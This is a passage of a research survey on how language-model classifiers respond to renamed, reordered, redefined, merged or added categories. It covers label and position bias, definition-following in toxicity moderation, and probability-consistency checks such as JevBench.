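In one question, Laya had to find the number that a short program would store. It correctly chose the definition "The exact integer result is 0" when that option's name was also "0". When the name "0" was moved to the definition "The exact integer result is -17", Laya chose that definition instead. The definitions alone were enough to answer both versions. Laya's modest accuracy on the original questions makes the exact percentages uncertain, and Sun and colleagues treat this test as showing only the direction of the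 effect.

Larger decision models are less affected by new names. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) tested models on classifying rows of data, such as a blood donor's record, and replaced category names like "no" and "yes" with "A" and "B" or with "false" and "true". Renaming or reordering the categories changed 2% to 8% of classifications for the decision models Jev, Kev-27B and Clef (an open model from Cloudflare), compared with 14% to 30% for the ordinary language models Qwen3.8-27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

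Jev's stability here is consistent with its flips in the swap test. Replacing "yes" with "A" removes a cue, whereas giving "yes" the definition of "no" makes that cue misleading. Testing replacement alone would therefore miss most of Jev's dependence on names.

### A favourite label or a favourite position

A model that often answers "A" may be biased towards the letter or towards the first option. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, separated these biases by asking models to choose freely among the labels ZK, MP, RV and QT, presented in varying order. One version of Cohere's Command model picked RV in 47 of 48 usable answers, wherever it appeared. Grok 3 picked the first option in all 50 of its answers, whatever its label.

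Such preferences were common across the 59 model versions in the study. Choices were significantly uneven in 55% of tests with arbitrary labels, 79% with ordered labels such as A1, and 78% with familiar words. Models favoured the first option in 266 of the 711 tests of position and avoided it in 211, so correcting every model for a preference for the first option would make many of them worse.

These choices had no wrong answer. To see whether labels and positions also affect answers to real questions, Satla and Nagaraj gave 60 reasoning questions, on topics such as dates and the order of events, to 41 model versions. Each model saw every question as written, with the labels shifted by one place, with the last option moved to the front, and then as written again.

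GPT-4o answered 39 of the 50 questions with objective answers correctly both before and after relabelling. Five right answers became wrong and five wrong ones became right, leaving the number of correct answers unchanged. One wrong answer changed to another wrong one. Repeating the original prompt changed four answers, so some of the eleven changes probably came from chance. GPT-4o answered only 31 questions correctly in all of the original, relabelled and reordered versions. Satla and Nagaraj chose this example after seeing the results, so it illustrates how changes can cancel out but doesn't show how often this happens.

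The table gives the changes beyond those from exact repetition, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Models | Versions | Extra changes after relabelling | Extra changes after reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, Llama and gpt-oss | 18 | 6.7 (4.6 to 8.8) | 8.2 (5.7 to 10.7) |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 10 | 11.8 (7.2 to 17.2) | 16.6 (11.8 to 21.4) |
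| o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | 13 | 0.7 (0.0 to 1.5) | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.2) |

The newer GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 group changed its answers more than the older models did. On the objective questions, reordering the categories changed 113 of the group's 500 answers, compared with 26 for exact repetition. Of the 113 changes, 48 corrected an error and 33 introduced one, so accuracy rose slightly.

The group with o3 and GPT-5 hardly changed. Both models reason before answering, which may explain their stability, but Satla and Nagaraj didn't vary reasoning within a model. The temperature settings also differed. The first two groups ran at zero, the least random setting, while requests to the third didn't specify a temperature.

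A strong preference when choosing freely among meaningless labels did not clearly predict unstable answers to real questions. Across 17 versions, the correlation between the strength of this preference and extra changes in answers was 0.04 for relabelling and 0.17 for reordering, and both intervals included zero. A developer therefore needs to test a model on the actual task.

### Reversing pairs of sentences

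The order of the options affects a model's answer most when the model has learned little about the subject. In *QFrBLiMa*, Chaoui and Khoury (2026) asked eight language models which of two sentences was typical of Quebec French. The sentences differed in a regional term, such as "casse-tête" in Quebec and "puzzle" in France. Every model judged 1,205 pairs in both orders. The models could also answer that the two sentences were equivalent, which counted as wrong.

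Gemini 3.8 Flash was right in both orders on 93.5% of pairs, Claude Opus 4.8 on 76.2% and GPT-5.4 on 66.6%. Mistral NeMo 12B, Qwen3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B were right in both orders on between 6.6% and 11.8% of pairs, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. These three models chose sentence A between 82% and 92% of the time, so they usually got a pair right in one order and wrong in the other.

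Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, chose A only 15% of the time, often called the sentences equivalent, and was wrong in both orders on 44.8% of pairs. Removing a preference for A would therefore improve its judgements little. In all of these tests, A was the label of the first option, so the results can't separate a preference for the letter from a preference for the position, unlike those of the test with ZK and RV.

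### Longer lists and longer tasks

*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go et al., 2026) tested ten decision models, including Jev and OpenAI's Decisions API, by rotating the correct option through every position. It compared each model's average accuracy with its worst-case accuracy, the share of questions the model answered correctly in every order tested. On MMLU-Pro, worst-case accuracy was between 36% and 87% of average accuracy, depending on the model.

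The loss grew with the number of options. When the task was to identify what a user wanted, OpenAI's model kept 97.8% of its accuracy with four options but only 44.2% with 151. Part of this decline comes from the measure, because the researchers tested as many orders as there were options. A model with an independent 1% chance of error in each order would be right in all 4 orders on 96% of questions, but in all 151 orders on only 22%. Real errors are not independent, so this example only illustrates the effect.

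Comparing two orders at a time avoids this problem. Averaged over seven datasets, the open model d3-mini gave different answers under two orders on 5.9% of questions, and Kev 4B did so on 17.7%. Small differences also add up when one decision leads to the next. On web tasks with at least five steps, the 27-billion-parameter Mammoth's worst-case success was 88.8% of its average after the first step and 53.8% by the fifth.

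Zhang, Ye and Zha found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions always gave the same decision to an identical request, but that reversing the order of the options changed 23% of its classifications. Across their three tasks, at least 92% of the changes were to the option now listed first. Among classifications with a probability of 0.8 or higher, 14% changed, so sending only low-confidence cases for a second check would miss many of these changes.

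### Labels in moral dilemmas

A model's preference for one position can even look like a moral value. Takemoto gave language models dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups, and reported that most models, like people, preferred to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated the test on Llama 2 7B. When they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", almost all of the model's apparent preferences reversed.

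The dilemmas were unbalanced. Choosing Case 1 counted as preferring the larger group in three-quarters of the dilemmas about group size, and as preferring pets in three-quarters of those about species. A model biased towards Case 1 would therefore seem to prefer larger groups and pets. Oh and Demberg generated a balanced set and measured how often four open models changed their answers after small edits.

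| Edit | Llama 2 7B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) | Llama 3.1 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put double bars between sections of the prompt | 25.4 | 11.5 | 28.2 | 10.9 |
| Change "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" | 53.2 | 38.3 | 36.4 | 19.8 |
| Swap the labels but leave the scenarios in place | 65.0 | 10.0 | 38.8 | 36.7 |
| Swap the scenarios but leave the labels in place | 51.7 | 78.2 | 43.1 | 19.3 |

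The models sampled their answers with some randomness, and the study did not measure how often answers flipped when the same prompt was repeated exactly. The double-bar edit, which is trivial, is a rough substitute. Changing to letters produced about 9 points more flips than the double bars in Llama 3.1 70B and 27 points more in Mistral 7B.

Oh and Demberg conclude that Mistral 7B prefers a particular label, but a preference for a position fits the results better. If the model preferred "Case 1", its choice of scenario would have changed whenever that label moved to the other scenario. But swapping only the labels changed 10% of its answers, while moving the scenarios changed 78%.

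They also argue that models this inconsistent cannot reason morally about dilemmas. As with the moral conversations and Reddit posts, many of these dilemmas have no clearly right answer, so a slight preference for an option's place in the order can decide the response. Across different wordings, the models were much more accurate when one option killed people and the other spared them. The flips are therefore good evidence against the preferences that earlier work reported, but weaker evidence about what the models do in clear cases.

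### Learning reversed labels from examples

Earlier research tested whether a model could learn a new meaning for a label from examples. A prompt might contain favourable film reviews marked "negative" and hostile ones marked "positive", followed by a new review to label. This is harder than the name swap of Sun and colleagues because the model must infer the reversal from the examples. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that large models could follow the reversed labels, while small ones kept to the usual meanings.

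Later studies of small models have had mixed results. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, and none ever adopted the reversed meanings. By contrast, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with just over a billion parameters improved on reversed-label tasks as the number of examples grew. Both results can hold, since a model may improve with more examples and still follow the usual meaning much of the time.

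*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a gradual change with model size. It measures the influence of the examples separately from that of the words' usual meanings in four models. At 0.6 billion parameters the two were almost equal, with the usual meanings having 1.03 times the influence of the examples. At 8 billion the ratio had fallen to 0.73, so the usual meanings still had a strong influence, but the examples outweighed it. Between these two sizes, the reversed answer's lead over the usual one grew from −0.03 to 1.05 in log-probability, which made it nearly three times as probable in the larger model.

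Size alone may not remove the problem in other settings. Jev flipped on a third of the yes/no swaps even though the prompt stated the new definitions, and renaming options changed 8% to 17% of the decisions of GPT-6 Luna Decisions. Neither test measured learning from examples, so these results don't contradict the trend with size.

### Remedies for names

The simplest remedy is to use neutral names and put all the meaning in the definitions. In Sun and colleagues' tests, this did not reduce Jev's balanced accuracy, which was 71.5% with neutral names and 71.1% with yes/no and false/true. Laya scored slightly lower with 0/1 (83.7%) than with yes/no (87.2%), but its answers flipped far less often. However, neutral letters halved Laya's accuracy on longer lists, so a developer should check accuracy as well as stability before renaming categories.

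Another option is to ask the question under both assignments of the names and average the scores for each definition. Suppose that an option's score is the sum of a part due to its name, a(n), and a part due to its definition, b(d). Averaged over the two assignments, the scores are

- "A human should inspect this run": ½[a(yes) + a(no)] + b(inspect)
- "No human attention is warranted": ½[a(yes) + a(no)] + b(no attention)

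The name terms are identical, so only the definitions determine which score is higher. This works even if the model's bias towards "yes" depends on the case. It fails to the extent that names and definitions interact, for instance if the model gives less weight to a definition that conflicts with its name. It also doubles the number of requests, and Sun and colleagues did not test it.

They do propose training models with randomised names, again without testing it. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* points to a related method called symbol tuning, which fine-tunes a model to rely less on the usual meanings of labels. There is also indirect evidence that training helps. Clef and Kev-27B, both trained from Qwen3.8-27B as decision models, changed far fewer classifications than that model did when the options had new names. Neither comparison isolates randomised names as the cause.

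### Remedies for order

Liu and colleagues compared eight ways to reduce the effect of category order, using a 1.7-billion-parameter decision model they trained for the comparison. The table shows the main results, averaged over seven datasets.

| Remedy | Average accuracy (%) | Further loss in the worst case (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9 | 10.4 |
| Subtract an estimated position preference | 67.9 | 12.5 |
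| Train twice on the data, with new orders each time | 68.6 | 9.8 |
| Average over 2 random orders | 68.3 | 7.0 |
| Average over 8 random orders | 68.7 | 3.5 |
| Make a shortlist, then average over its rotations | 68.5 | 0.0 |
| Process each option separately from the question | 60.5 | 0.0 |
| Tree attention, used in training | 67.9 | 0.0 |
| Tree attention, added after training | 66.8 | 0.0 |

Subtracting a single position preference failed because the effect of order differed between questions. However, Liu and colleagues had balanced the positions of the right answers in their training data, which probably left little general preference to remove. The method might work better on GPT-6 Luna Decisions, whose flips nearly all favoured the first option.

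Training on shuffled orders helped only slightly. Four passes through the data with new orders reduced the worst-case loss to 9.5 points, while four passes with a fixed order raised it to 14.2. This suggests that shuffling protected the model, but the extra repetition seems to have caused overfitting that cancelled most of the benefit. Training with randomised names might face the same trade-off.

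Averaging over orders works with any model that returns probabilities, including closed ones, but using eight orders requires eight requests. The shortlist method removed the remaining sensitivity but used 14 to 32 times as many tokens as the original. Processing options separately used few tokens but was inaccurate, especially on questions containing "not", because the model could no longer use the question as context when processing each option.

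Tree attention avoids most of these drawbacks. The model processes each option with the question but without access to the other options, and gives every option the same starting position. A final step then compares all the options. Because an option's representation doesn't depend on its place in the list, reordering cannot change the answer, and one pass is enough. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so a customer who can only send requests to Jev or OpenAI can't add it.

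Sorting the options before the model sees them also guarantees a stable answer, and Clef's published code does this. But sorting only hides a preference for the first position, since the same option benefits every time. If the code sorts by name, renaming a category can move it to a different position and expose the preference again.

None of the remedies for order effects prevents a model from following a misleading category name. With tree attention, the name is still part of the option's text, so a model like Laya could give the same wrong answer in every order.

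## Changing what the categories mean

A category can also keep its name while its definition changes. Suppose a games company asks a model to flag "toxic" chat messages, and a player writes, "You're useless, uninstall." The message is toxic if the company's definition covers anything that spoils the game for others, but not if it covers only attacks on people's race, religion, gender or similar traits. The model should apply the definition in the prompt, even where that differs from the concept of toxicity it learned in training.

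Changing a definition can go wrong in two ways. The model may keep using the concept it learned and flag the message whichever definition it is given. Or the company may paste in the wrong definition, and the model may apply it to thousands of messages just as confidently, so nobody notices. Preventing one failure can make the other worse, because a model that always follows the prompt will also follow a mistaken one.

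### The Redefine task

An early test of whether models keep a learned concept came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the eleven winning tasks. One of them, Redefine, has 1,244 questions. A typical one redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, with 4 and 3 as the options. Human annotators agreed with the intended answer on every question sampled. In every family of models, the largest did worse than the smallest. The smallest models all scored above chance, but in more than half of the families the largest model scored at or below chance.

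McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. But the small models may not have understood the redefinitions. In another question, the model must treat "998+109" as text and give its first digit. The right answer is 9, while the first digit of the sum, 1107, is 1. A model that can't add and repeats a digit from the prompt would get both questions right. Part of the decline may therefore come from larger models getting better at the ordinary task.

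Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, found that performance on six of the eleven winning tasks recovered in still larger models. They used Google's PaLM, which had up to 540 billion parameters. Redefine was not one of the six. One solved example in the prompt stopped performance from declining as models grew. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the example improved performance by about 6 percentage points, but only in the largest model.

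Later models can reason at length before they answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave Redefine to Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini with different amounts of reasoning. Claude did better when it reasoned for longer, while the two OpenAI models did about the same. The experiment varied the amount of reasoning, not model size, so it doesn't show whether larger models still do worse.

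The effect of size persisted on related tasks. *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) gave new values to physical constants and units, and found that larger models fell back on the memorised values more often. Different prompts changed how often this happened but never eliminated it. However, some of the harder questions have debatable answers. One asks for the Earth's surface area when π is redefined as 100, and a model could reasonably reply that renaming a number doesn't change the Earth's size.

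*Code over Words* (2026) used the puzzle game Baba Is You, in which players rewrite the rules. For example, the rule "WALL IS YOU" puts the player in control of the wall. Larger models were often worse than smaller ones at predicting the next word under such rules when the prompt was in ordinary language, but did better when the prompt expressed the rules as code. Models may therefore have less trouble applying an unusual rule than setting aside the usual associations of its words.

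### Errors that better prompts leave in place

Companies' definitions are less clear-cut than π = 462, and most overlap with the concept the model already has. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, studied such definitions using five sets of human-labelled texts: two of tweets and one each of game chat, Fox News comments and forum comments. Each set had its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive language. They tested nine models, from 7 to 671 billion parameters: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3, Qwen2.5 72B, three Llama models and three Mistral models. The models had to answer immediately in a fixed format.

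When the prompt gave only the category's name, the models agreed with the human labels 80.3% of the time. Adding the dataset's definition raised this to 82.0%. Agreement was 81.5% with four labelled examples, and using software to choose the examples did not improve it.

Casanova and colleagues then examined the cases each model got wrong from the name alone. Other prompts corrected 34.8% of these errors on average, ranging from 27.8% for Qwen2.5 72B to 44.2% for Mistral Small 24B. The researchers conclude that no prompt corrects nearly two-thirds of the errors, but the 34.8% figure doesn't quite support this. It is an average over attempts, so an error that one prompt corrects and another doesn't counts as only partly corrected. The share of errors that no prompt corrects could therefore be well below two-thirds. The average also includes prompts with definitions borrowed from other datasets,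 which weren't meant to help.

We can estimate the effect of the right definition by itself. It changed 11.3% of verdicts. With only two categories, every change either corrects an error or creates one, so if c is the share corrected and n the share of new errors,

c + n = 11.3 and c − n = 82.0 − 80.3 = 1.7

This gives c = 6.5 and n = 4.8. The right definition corrected about a third of the original errors (6.5 out of 19.7) and made about 6% of the originally right answers wrong.

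A high correction rate doesn't always mean a large gain in accuracy. When given a borrowed definition of hate speech, Mistral Small 24B corrected 73.7% of its errors but also changed 21.0% of its right answers to wrong ones. It had started with more than three times as many right answers as errors, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled.

Confident errors were the hardest to correct. With prompting, models corrected 51.8% of the errors they had made with 60% to 70% confidence, but only 20.8% of those made with more than 90%. In a separate test, six of the models got three chances to correct each error. The researchers added examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider, but the models corrected only 18.7% of the errors in total. However, each prompt also showed the model its earlier answers and confidence, which may have encouraged it to repeat those answers.

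Some of these errors may be mistakes in the labels. If an annotator applied the definition carelessly, a model that applies it correctly will seem to repeat an error, probably with high confidence. Casanova and colleagues repeated the analysis on a dataset designed to reduce a known labelling bias against comments that mention particular groups. The correction rates were still between 25% and 38%, so that bias is an unlikely explanation, but ordinary labelling mistakes are still possible.

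### Fit between the model's concept and the definition

If learned concepts limit what a prompt can achieve, a model should do better where its concept already matches the definition. To measure this match, Casanova and colleagues asked each model, "In your own words, what makes content toxic?" They then used six encoders, programs that turn a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Their measure, Definition-Specific Familiarity, is the average similarity between the model's explanation x and the dataset's definition d:

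DSF = (1/6) Σₑ cos(φₑ(x), φₑ(d))

Here φₑ(x) is the vector that encoder e gives for text x, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Computing DSF requires no labelled cases, so a company could use it before choosing a model.

Across 54 combinations of model and dataset, DSF had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy when the prompt gave only the category's name. Much of this came from differences between datasets, and controlling for them reduced the correlation to 0.41. Measures of whether a model had memorised the texts were not positively related to accuracy. When the prompt included the definition, the correlation between DSF and accuracy fell to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant. The drop is consistent with the definition supplying some of what a poorly matched model lacks.

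The evidence that the match itself improves accuracy is weaker. The analysis controls for differences between datasets but not between models, and a better model might both explain toxicity more fully and classify comments more accurately. Similarity between vectors can also miss important differences between definitions. Two definitions may share most of their words and differ only on whether an insult has to target a group, which determines how to classify "You're useless, uninstall."

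### Borrowed definitions and unchanged confidence

Casanova and colleagues tested how the models handled a wrong definition by giving them definitions from other datasets. The table shows the effects on all nine models. Bias is the share of texts the model labelled toxic minus the share the human annotators labelled toxic, in percentage points.

| Definition in the prompt | Scope | Verdicts changed (%) | Bias | Average confidence (%) |
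|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | – | 11.3 | reference | 88.1 |
| Hate speech (Twitter) | Attacks on groups only | 23.1 | −12.1 | 88.1 |
| Hate speech (Fox News) | Attacks on identity only | 17.5 | −7.2 | 90.6 |
| Toxic game chat (GameTox) | Insults and threats of any kind | 15.4 | +0.5 | 86.5 |
| Offensive language (OLID) | Insults, threats and swearing | 10.9 | +5.1 | 89.1 |
| General toxicity | Anything rude or disrespectful | 9.2 | +8.8 | 85.0 |
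| Gaming toxicity (CONDA) | Includes sarcasm and veiled insults | 13.3 | +13.1 | 88.5 |

Compared with the original labels, the models flagged too few texts when given narrow definitions and too many when given broad ones. But their confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, compared with 87% when they had no definition. A company that sends low-confidence cases to a person would therefore get no warning that it had pasted in the wrong policy.

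Casanova and colleagues call this a critical calibration failure, but also point out that the model cannot determine which policy the company intended. A reported confidence of 90% can reasonably mean a 90% chance that the message fits the definition provided, so a model that correctly applies a clear but mistaken definition should report high confidence. The larger mistake is to use this number to check the definition. The company could instead compare the model's verdicts with its own on a small set of messages.

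The models' accuracy was 82.0% with the datasets' own definitions of hate speech and 82.6% with the definition borrowed from the Fox News dataset. The difference is probably due to the second average leaving out the Fox News comments, for which that definition was the right one. Those comments were difficult, and no borrowed definition gave more than 78.4% accuracy on them. The gaming definition came from outside the five datasets, so its average includes all of them. It lowered accuracy to 76.4%.

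The choice of definition still mattered. On the Fox News comments, accuracy ranged from 61.6% to 78.4% across the borrowed definitions, and Casanova and colleagues contrast this 17-point range with an average difference of 5 points between models. The range was smaller on the other four datasets, at 6 to 8 points, which is only slightly more than the difference between models.

### Incorrect definitions

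*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) also used false definitions, whereas a borrowed definition is at least reasonable for some purpose. In e-SNLI, one of the paper's four tasks, the model judges whether a second sentence must be true given the first (entailment), might be true (neutral) or can't be true (contradiction). A slightly incorrect definition described entailment as meaning that the second sentence is possibly true, and an incorrect one described contradiction as meaning that the second sentence must be true.

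The other tasks were sorting posts by the aspect of well-being they concern (WellXplain), separating hate speech from offensive and normal posts (HateXplain), and deciding whether evidence supports a claim (WiCE). The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 1 for perfect agreement with the labels and 0 for random answers. Each cell gives the scores with incorrect, slightly incorrect and correct definitions, in that order.

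| Task | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | Phi-3 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | declined / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.08 / 0.32 / 0.36 | 0.22 / 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.20 / 0.48 / 0.40 |
| WellXplain | 0.31 / 0.31 / 0.38 | 0.16 / 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.29 / 0.35 / 0.38 | 0.18 / 0.20 / 0.20 |
| HateXplain | 0.31 / 0.36 / 0.44 | 0.10 / 0.13 / 0.15 | 0.11 / 0.08 / 0.14 | 0.05 / 0.07 / 0.09 |
| WiCE | 0.13 / 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.09 / 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.04 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.03 / 0.05 |

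On e-SNLI, Llama 3 scored little better than chance with incorrect definitions, while Phi-3's scores hardly changed. GPT-4 identified the incorrect definitions as inconsistent and declined to answer. This is the most useful response to a bad definition in any of these studies, but a typed decision model can't give it because it has to choose from its list. On the other three tasks, GPT-4 answered despite the incorrect definitions, and its scores fell.

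Small differences in the table mean little, because Mohammadi and colleagues report three scores for Mistral 7B on e-SNLI with correct definitions, from different parts of the study, and they range from 0.32 to 0.51. Mistral scored 0.57 without definitions. GPT-4 also did slightly better on this task without them, at 0.86, but both models scored higher with definitions on HateXplain. Definitions seem to help least where a model's learned concept already matches the annotators'.

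### Rotated definitions

In another test, Mohammadi and colleagues assigned the correct definitions to the wrong names, in every possible arrangement. This produces the same prompts as moving the names and leaving the definitions in place, as in the yes/no swap that misled Laya. GPT-4's score on e-SNLI fell only from 0.83 to an average of 0.74 across the wrong arrangements.

Mohammadi and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that models generally prioritise the supplied definitions. Their scoring points to the opposite conclusion for GPT-4. In their example, Llama 3 picks whichever name is given the definition of "neutral", and they count this as an error when that name isn't "neutral". A model that followed the definitions would therefore score very low. With three equally common categories, moving all three definitions to different names would make every answer that correctly followed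 them count as wrong, and swapping two would reduce the model's score to chance. Its average over the five wrong arrangements would be about −0.2 times its normal score, which is −0.17 for GPT-4. GPT-4's actual score of 0.74 means that it mostly kept to the usual meanings of the names.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how often GPT-4 followed the definitions, if we assume that every answer followed either the definition or the name's usual meaning.

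| Task | Score, correct arrangement | Score, wrong arrangements | Estimated share of answers following the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.83 | 0.74 | 9% |
| HateXplain | 0.42 | 0.27 | 30% |
| WellXplain | 0.35 | 0.17 | 49% |

Some of the lost agreement may come from confusion, with the model following neither the supplied definition nor its own learned one. Even so, the order of the tasks is consistent with models relying more on a supplied definition in specialised areas, where they have learned less about the categories.

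### When a later sentence undoes a redefinition

A model may apply a new definition at first and then stop applying it as the text continues. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words. For example, they told the model to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and then had it complete "The cat chased the tiny gray ...". Across all pairs, the redefinition raised the average probability of the instructed word ("letter" in this example) from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

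They then put one sentence between the redefinition and the incomplete sentence, without saying what it was for. The table uses simplified examples.

| Sentence after "letter" is redefined as "mouse" | How it uses the words | Effect on the completion |
|---|---|---|
| The letter eats crumbs. | "Letter" has its new meaning | Almost none; "letter" stays ahead |
| She posted the letter. | "Letter" has its old meaning | "Letter" becomes less likely but stays ahead |
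| The mouse eats crumbs. | The animal has its usual name | "Mouse" moves back ahead |
| She posted the mouse. | "Mouse" means letter, the reverse of the instruction | "Mouse" moves back ahead |

The same sentences had little effect without a redefinition, but when there was one, a single ordinary use of the usual word reversed it. A sentence that agreed with the redefinition preserved its effect but did not strengthen it.

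This matters for moderation because the text to be judged normally comes after the definition. If a company gives "toxic" a narrow meaning and players then use the word in its everyday sense, their chat could pull the model back towards its learned concept. The experiment doesn't show that this happens. It tested one model without reasoning, and it measured which word the model produced, not how it classified a text. An instruction to read "letter" as "mouse" also doesn't clearly require the model to write "letter" when referring to the animal.

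### Why models seem both to follow and to ignore definitions

Casanova and colleagues conclude that models faithfully follow wrong definitions and that most errors remain even when the definition is right. These findings are compatible if a definition mainly changes the model's threshold for flagging. Suppose a model ranks messages from friendly to vicious and flags everything above a threshold. A broad definition lowers the threshold and a narrow one raises it, which changes the number of flags but affects only messages near the threshold. A message that the model wrongly ranks near the top stays flagged under almost any definition, which would explain why confident errors rarely change.

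The gaming definition provides some evidence for this. In the six models of the main analysis, it lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 75.9%. AUC, which depends only on the ranking, barely fell, from 0.86 to 0.84, so a different cut-off could probably have recovered much of the lost accuracy. The Twitter definition of hate speech changed the ranking more, with an AUC of 0.79, although that average covers only four of the datasets. Some change is expected, because under this definition a severe personal insult should rank below a mild slur against a group.

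The studies also seem to disagree because they keep different things fixed and can therefore detect different failures.

| Test | What stays fixed | What it can detect | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine | The question; the new definition decides the answer | Keeping the learned concept | Following the definition from copying the prompt |
| Right definition added (Casanova and colleagues) | The texts and their labels | Errors that survive the definition | A stubborn model from a wrong label |
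| Borrowed definition (Casanova and colleagues) | The texts and their original labels | A shift in the number of flags, and confidence that gives no warning | Ignoring the definition from following one that rarely changes the answer |
| Rotated definitions (Mohammadi and colleagues) | The texts and their original labels | Keeping the usual meaning of the names | Following the definitions from being confused by them |
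| Redefined word (Goworek and Dubossarsky) | The sentence to complete | Accepting a redefinition and later losing it | A change in understanding from a change in word choice |

High accuracy with a borrowed definition therefore does not prove that a model handles definitions well. The old and new definitions agree on most messages, so the model would get the same score on those messages by ignoring the new one. A better test would use messages on which the definitions disagree, such as "You're useless, uninstall", and label each one under both definitions. Comparing the model's answers with both sets of labels would then show whether it follows the prompt or keeps its learned concept. None of the three studies of category definitions and redefined words labelled its cases this way, but a company changing its policy could do so with a few dozen of its own messages.

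## Merging, splitting, adding and removing categories

Companies also change the list of categories when they merge, split, open or close teams. A tester then can't work out the correct new verdict just by translating the old one into the new list. Suppose a model gives a message a probability of 0.40 for engineering, 0.35 for billing and 0.25 for retention. If the company merges billing and retention into "accounts", accounts should have a probability of 0.60, so the verdict should change from engineering to accounts, even though engineering is still on the list. Tests of changed lists therefore compare probabilities as well as verdicts.

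### What the probabilities should do

Suppose the model gives the double-charge message 0.60 for billing, 0.30 for engineering and 0.10 for retention. The table shows what consistency then requires.

| Change to the question | Requirement | A consistent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Merge billing and retention into "accounts" | The merged option carries the sum of its parts | accounts 0.70, engineering 0.30 |
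| Split billing into "invoices" and "refunds" | The parts add up to the whole | invoices 0.15, refunds 0.45, the rest unchanged |
| Ask whether the message belongs with billing, then whether it does not | The two answers sum to one | 0.60 and 0.40 |
| Remove retention | The remaining options keep their proportions | billing 0.67, engineering 0.33 |
| Add "catering" | The original options keep their proportions | catering 0.01, billing 0.594, engineering 0.297, retention 0.099 |

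Like flip rates, these checks work on unlabelled messages. The first three requirements follow directly from the rules of probability. The last two also assume that the options are separate possibilities and that their meanings stay the same when the list changes.

### The dispute over irrelevant options

The last two rows apply the choice axiom that R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Each option i has a fixed strength vᵢ, and the probability of choosing it from a list S is

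P(i | S) = vᵢ / Σⱼ vⱼ

where the sum covers the options in S. The ratio of two options' probabilities is then vᵢ / vⱼ, whatever else is on the list. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

People's preferences break this rule. In a well-known example, a commuter is equally likely to travel by car or by red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus. Luce's axiom gives each option one-third, so the car's share falls even though the new bus differs from the old one only in colour. More plausibly, the car keeps one-half and the buses share the rest. Decoys cause a different failure, in which adding a slightly worse version of one product can attract buyers to the better version.

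Feng accepts that the axiom fails for preferences but applies it to decision models because their outputs are supposed to be probabilities. JevBench treats each output as the probability that an option is correct, given that one of the listed options is correct. If μ(i) is the model's probability for option i before any list is imposed, its probability within list S is μ(i) / μ(S), and the ratio of the probabilities of options i and j is μ(i) / μ(j) in every list that contains both. The axiom therefore follows from conditional probability, without any theory of how people choose.

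This reasoning requires options that don't overlap. A near-duplicate such as "payments" beside "billing" names the same possibility twice, so JevBench treats it as a split and requires the probabilities of the two to add up to billing's original 0.60. JevBench leaves out decoys because a case that fits the decoy also fits the better option.

The argument is convincing as long as the new option doesn't change what the old ones mean. If a list gives category names without definitions, adding "refunds" suggests that "billing" no longer covers refunds, so the proportions should change. A clean test needs a plainly off-topic option, such as "catering".

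The rules for removal and duplication also conflict in practice. Suppose a model scores each option in isolation, giving billing 6, engineering 3 and retention 1. Removing retention leaves billing and engineering at two to one, as required. But adding an exact copy of billing raises billing's combined share from 0.60 to 0.75 and cuts engineering's from 0.30 to 0.19. To avoid this, a model has to compare the options with each other, which also gives irrelevant options a way to influence the result.

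### JevBench

JevBench, from November 2026, checks 50 such relations on 21 open models with 48 million to 9.7 billion parameters. The reported version applies each relation to 24 questions about synthetic business cases. A model passes a test if its probabilities are within 0.05 of what the relation requires. The coherence score averages the pass rates for five groups of relations, and it ranged from 56.5 for Laya to 83.9 for Open-Jev-9B.

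The table gives the pass rates for changed lists and negation. The last column is for the uniform model, the reference that ignores its input and scores 89.4.

| Change | Average pass rate (%) | Lowest and highest model (%) | Uniform model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge two options | 59 | 0 to 96 | 0 |
| Split an option by a condition | 58 | 13 to 88 | 0 |
| Add an exact copy of an option | 67 | 0 to 96 | 0 |
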